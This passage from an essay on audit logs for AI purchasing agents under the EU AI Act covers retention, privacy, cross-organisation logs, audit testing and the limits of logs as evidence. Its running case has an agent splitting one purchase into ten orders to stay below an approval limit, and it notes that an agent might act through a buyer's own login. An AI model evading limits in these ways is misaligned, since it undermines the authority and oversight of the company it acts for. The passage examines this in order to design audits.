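Some researchers interpret the logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act more strictly. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding compliance gaps, makes the operator's identity a mandatory field and counts logs that aren't linked to the system's version as a gap, though Article 12 lists neither requirement for ordinary high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. According to Surapani and colleagues, the law requires that the chain of authorisation can be reconstructed for agents that count as high-risk.

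The best support for the stricter reading is that Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". An agent that acts for many employees with different powers can hardly be traceable if its log doesn't distinguish between those employees. The argument is weaker for a program that only sorts X-ray images for one clinic.

Technical standards may eventually fill in the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging was in final draft and that its European counterpart was at an earlier stage.

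A good log doesn't satisfy the Act's separate requirement for human oversight. None of these rules applies before December 2027, and they would not normally cover an agent that only buys parts. Halden's reasons for keeping records are its contracts, its accounts and its need to know what happened.

Developers may have their own reasons to keep logs. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which eight employees of a start-up planned how to meet the Act's requirements. They thought logging was worthwhile because it would also help them diagnose errors that customers reported, but they saw little value in formal risk management and technical documentation. One engineer said that the team could now "trace exactly what happened". This is one small company, but its experience suggests that developers will add technical logs before other records. A record of who had authority to approve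 a purchase doesn't help anyone fix a bug, so someone outside the engineering team will probably have to ask for it.

### Staff privacy and retention

A log that records who invoked the agent and who approved each order also shows when each employee works, how many requests they handle and how often they make mistakes. Managers could use it to rank buyers. Buyers who expect this may avoid the agent or order parts through a colleague's account, which would make the log less accurate.

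The start-up in *Engaged AI Governance* logged use by customer organisation rather than by individual, and found that recording individuals might conflict with privacy. An audit of authority, however, needs to identify the individual as well. Halden could store staff numbers in the log and leave the list of names with the personnel department, which would release a name only for an investigation. It should also tell employees what it records and why. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk AI system at work, and there is no good reason to be less open about a purchasing agent.

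Transparency logs raise a privacy problem because more people may be able to see them. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let a company register only a fingerprint of a conversation and keep the content elsewhere. The registration still shows when something happened, so a competitor might be able to estimate how many orders Halden places. Short data is also easy to guess from its fingerprint. If Halden has 300 employees, anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all 300 staff numbers and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

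Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 places a matching duty on providers (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Both duties cover only logs under the party's control. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the deployer needs a contract that lets it copy them, especially before it changes vendor.

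Keeping records for six months is not long enough for a commercial dispute. In England, for example, a supplier normally has six years to sue for breach of contract. If Halden refused to pay for the September orders in October 2026, the supplier could sue as late as October 2032. By then the employees may have left, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model, so nobody could rerun it.

Halden doesn't have to keep everything for that long. The record of the sixth order takes up almost no space and contains little personal information, so the company could reasonably keep it, and the mandates it refers to, for as long as it might face a claim. The full text of conversations with the agent is more sensitive, so Halden could delete it after a year unless a dispute had begun. Reece points out that signatures on records kept for many years must remain hard to forge throughout, even if someone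 builds a quantum computer that can break present methods. One remedy is to sign old records again with newer methods before the original methods become unsafe.

### Joining the logs of several organisations

Halden's records contain the sourcing firm's reference, Q-940, but not why the firm's agent chose the supplier. The firm knows why, but it does not know that Halden's agent then split the purchase. Reece therefore wants every participant to keep a record of its own part that nobody can alter unnoticed, and wants these records to fit together into one account.

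According to Reid and colleagues, this requires identities that every participant can check, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature by each organisation on the records of its own agents. They note that the signature proves only that the organisation committed itself to a version of events, not that the events happened. This is still useful because, if the sourcing firm has signed a record stating that its agent checked the supplier in a business register, it can't later claim that Halden had agreed to do the checking.

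Separate logs can be hard to match. If the supplier's system discards Halden's identifiers, an auditor may have to compare amounts and times, which is difficult if Halden sent ten orders of €4,900 within seconds. If Halden's clock runs forty seconds ahead of the supplier's, an order may appear to have arrived before Halden sent it. The same word can also mean different things in different logs. In Halden's log, "approved" may mean that a person with authority agreed, while in the sourcing firm's it may mean that a supplier passed an automatic check.

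The shared identifiers that make it easy to join records also let each company learn about the others. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain of participants with a meaningless code at the boundary between organisations. The company that created the code can then keep the list that explains it until an auditor needs that list. Surapani and colleagues point out that no shared mechanism exists for combining evidence when a workflow passes personal data between several organisations.

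Until one does, the practical solution is a contract. Halden's agreement with the sourcing firm could require both to store the same reference for each search, to keep records for the same number of years and to hand over the relevant ones within, say, five working days of a dispute. Large companies can insist on such terms. Halden could probably get them from a small sourcing firm, but not from a leading AI provider.

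### Testing an audit before it is needed

A company can store every field and still be unable to explain an order. Reid and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to reconstruct, for a sample of completed tasks, what happened, why it happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. The organisation then measures how accurate and confident the reviewers were, how long they took and which handovers between agents they missed.

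For a purchase, the test needs questions with definite answers. Halden could give a reviewer from another department the records of one order and ask whose authority the agent was using, which limit applied then, who held the authorising role, and what the purchase cost in total. Someone who knows the facts would prepare the answers in advance. Some cases should deliberately leave out a fact, so that the right answer is that the records don't show it. A reviewer who names an approver the records don't show is guessing, and would probably guess in a real investigation too.

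If reviewers solve ten cases out of ten, this shows that the records can work, but not that they usually will. Reviewers who fail 26% of such cases on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of solving all ten. With thirty cases, the failure rate that gives the same chance of a perfect result is about 9.5%.

Janssen has planned an experiment on which records reviewers need. One panel of experts would receive a plain log of actions, a second would also see how the actions were connected, and a third would see the legal categories as well. He commits in advance to treating his criterion as false or trivial for this setting if the first panel answers questions about these connections as well as the third does. The July 2026 report contains no results, so the criterion so far rests on argument alone. Halden could run a small version by giving half its reviewers an ordinary software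 log and the other half records like the one for order 6.

Halden should run the test under realistic conditions. An auditor with a week and help from the engineer who built the system will reconstruct almost anything, but in a real dispute the engineer may have left and the supplier's lawyers may want an answer within days.

### What logs cannot prove

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody has changed a record since it was stored. Janssen stresses that this doesn't settle a legal question, and that even a record with the right categories and connections may be incomplete or dishonest. Logging more entries of the same kind doesn't help, because a million entries marked "permitted" are no better evidence of the head of procurement's authority than a single entry is.

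A complete chain of grants doesn't prove that the agent acted under it, since the agent may have used the buyer's own login. Reece advises that if software can't rule this out, it should report that it couldn't determine whether the grant governed the action, not that the check succeeded.

A record of an approval shows that someone used the approver's account to agree to a particular action. Reece treats whether the details appeared on the approver's screen, and whether the approver read or understood them, as separate questions. The time between the request and the click is limited evidence of reading. Nobody reads a page of order details in half a second, but an approver who took a minute may have been on the phone instead of reading.

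Reid and colleagues say that the agent's written reasoning, though not fully reliable, is one of the best tools for understanding its decisions. If Halden's agent had written that it was splitting the purchase to stay below the limit, the auditor would have had good reason to examine its settings. If it had written nothing about the limit, the limit could still have influenced its decision.

Timing can also make it unclear whether an order was authorised. Suppose the head of procurement withdraws the agent's authority at the same moment as the agent sends an order. Bucci and Lu regard such overlaps as unavoidable and recommend deciding beforehand whether actions already under way may finish. Halden's rules must determine whether the order stands, because the log can only record the two times.

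The job number in the record is evidence that the ten orders met one need, but someone at Halden had to enter it. If that person gave all the factory's parts the same number to save time, ten unrelated orders would look like one split purchase. The auditor would have to ask the factory's staff what the parts were for.
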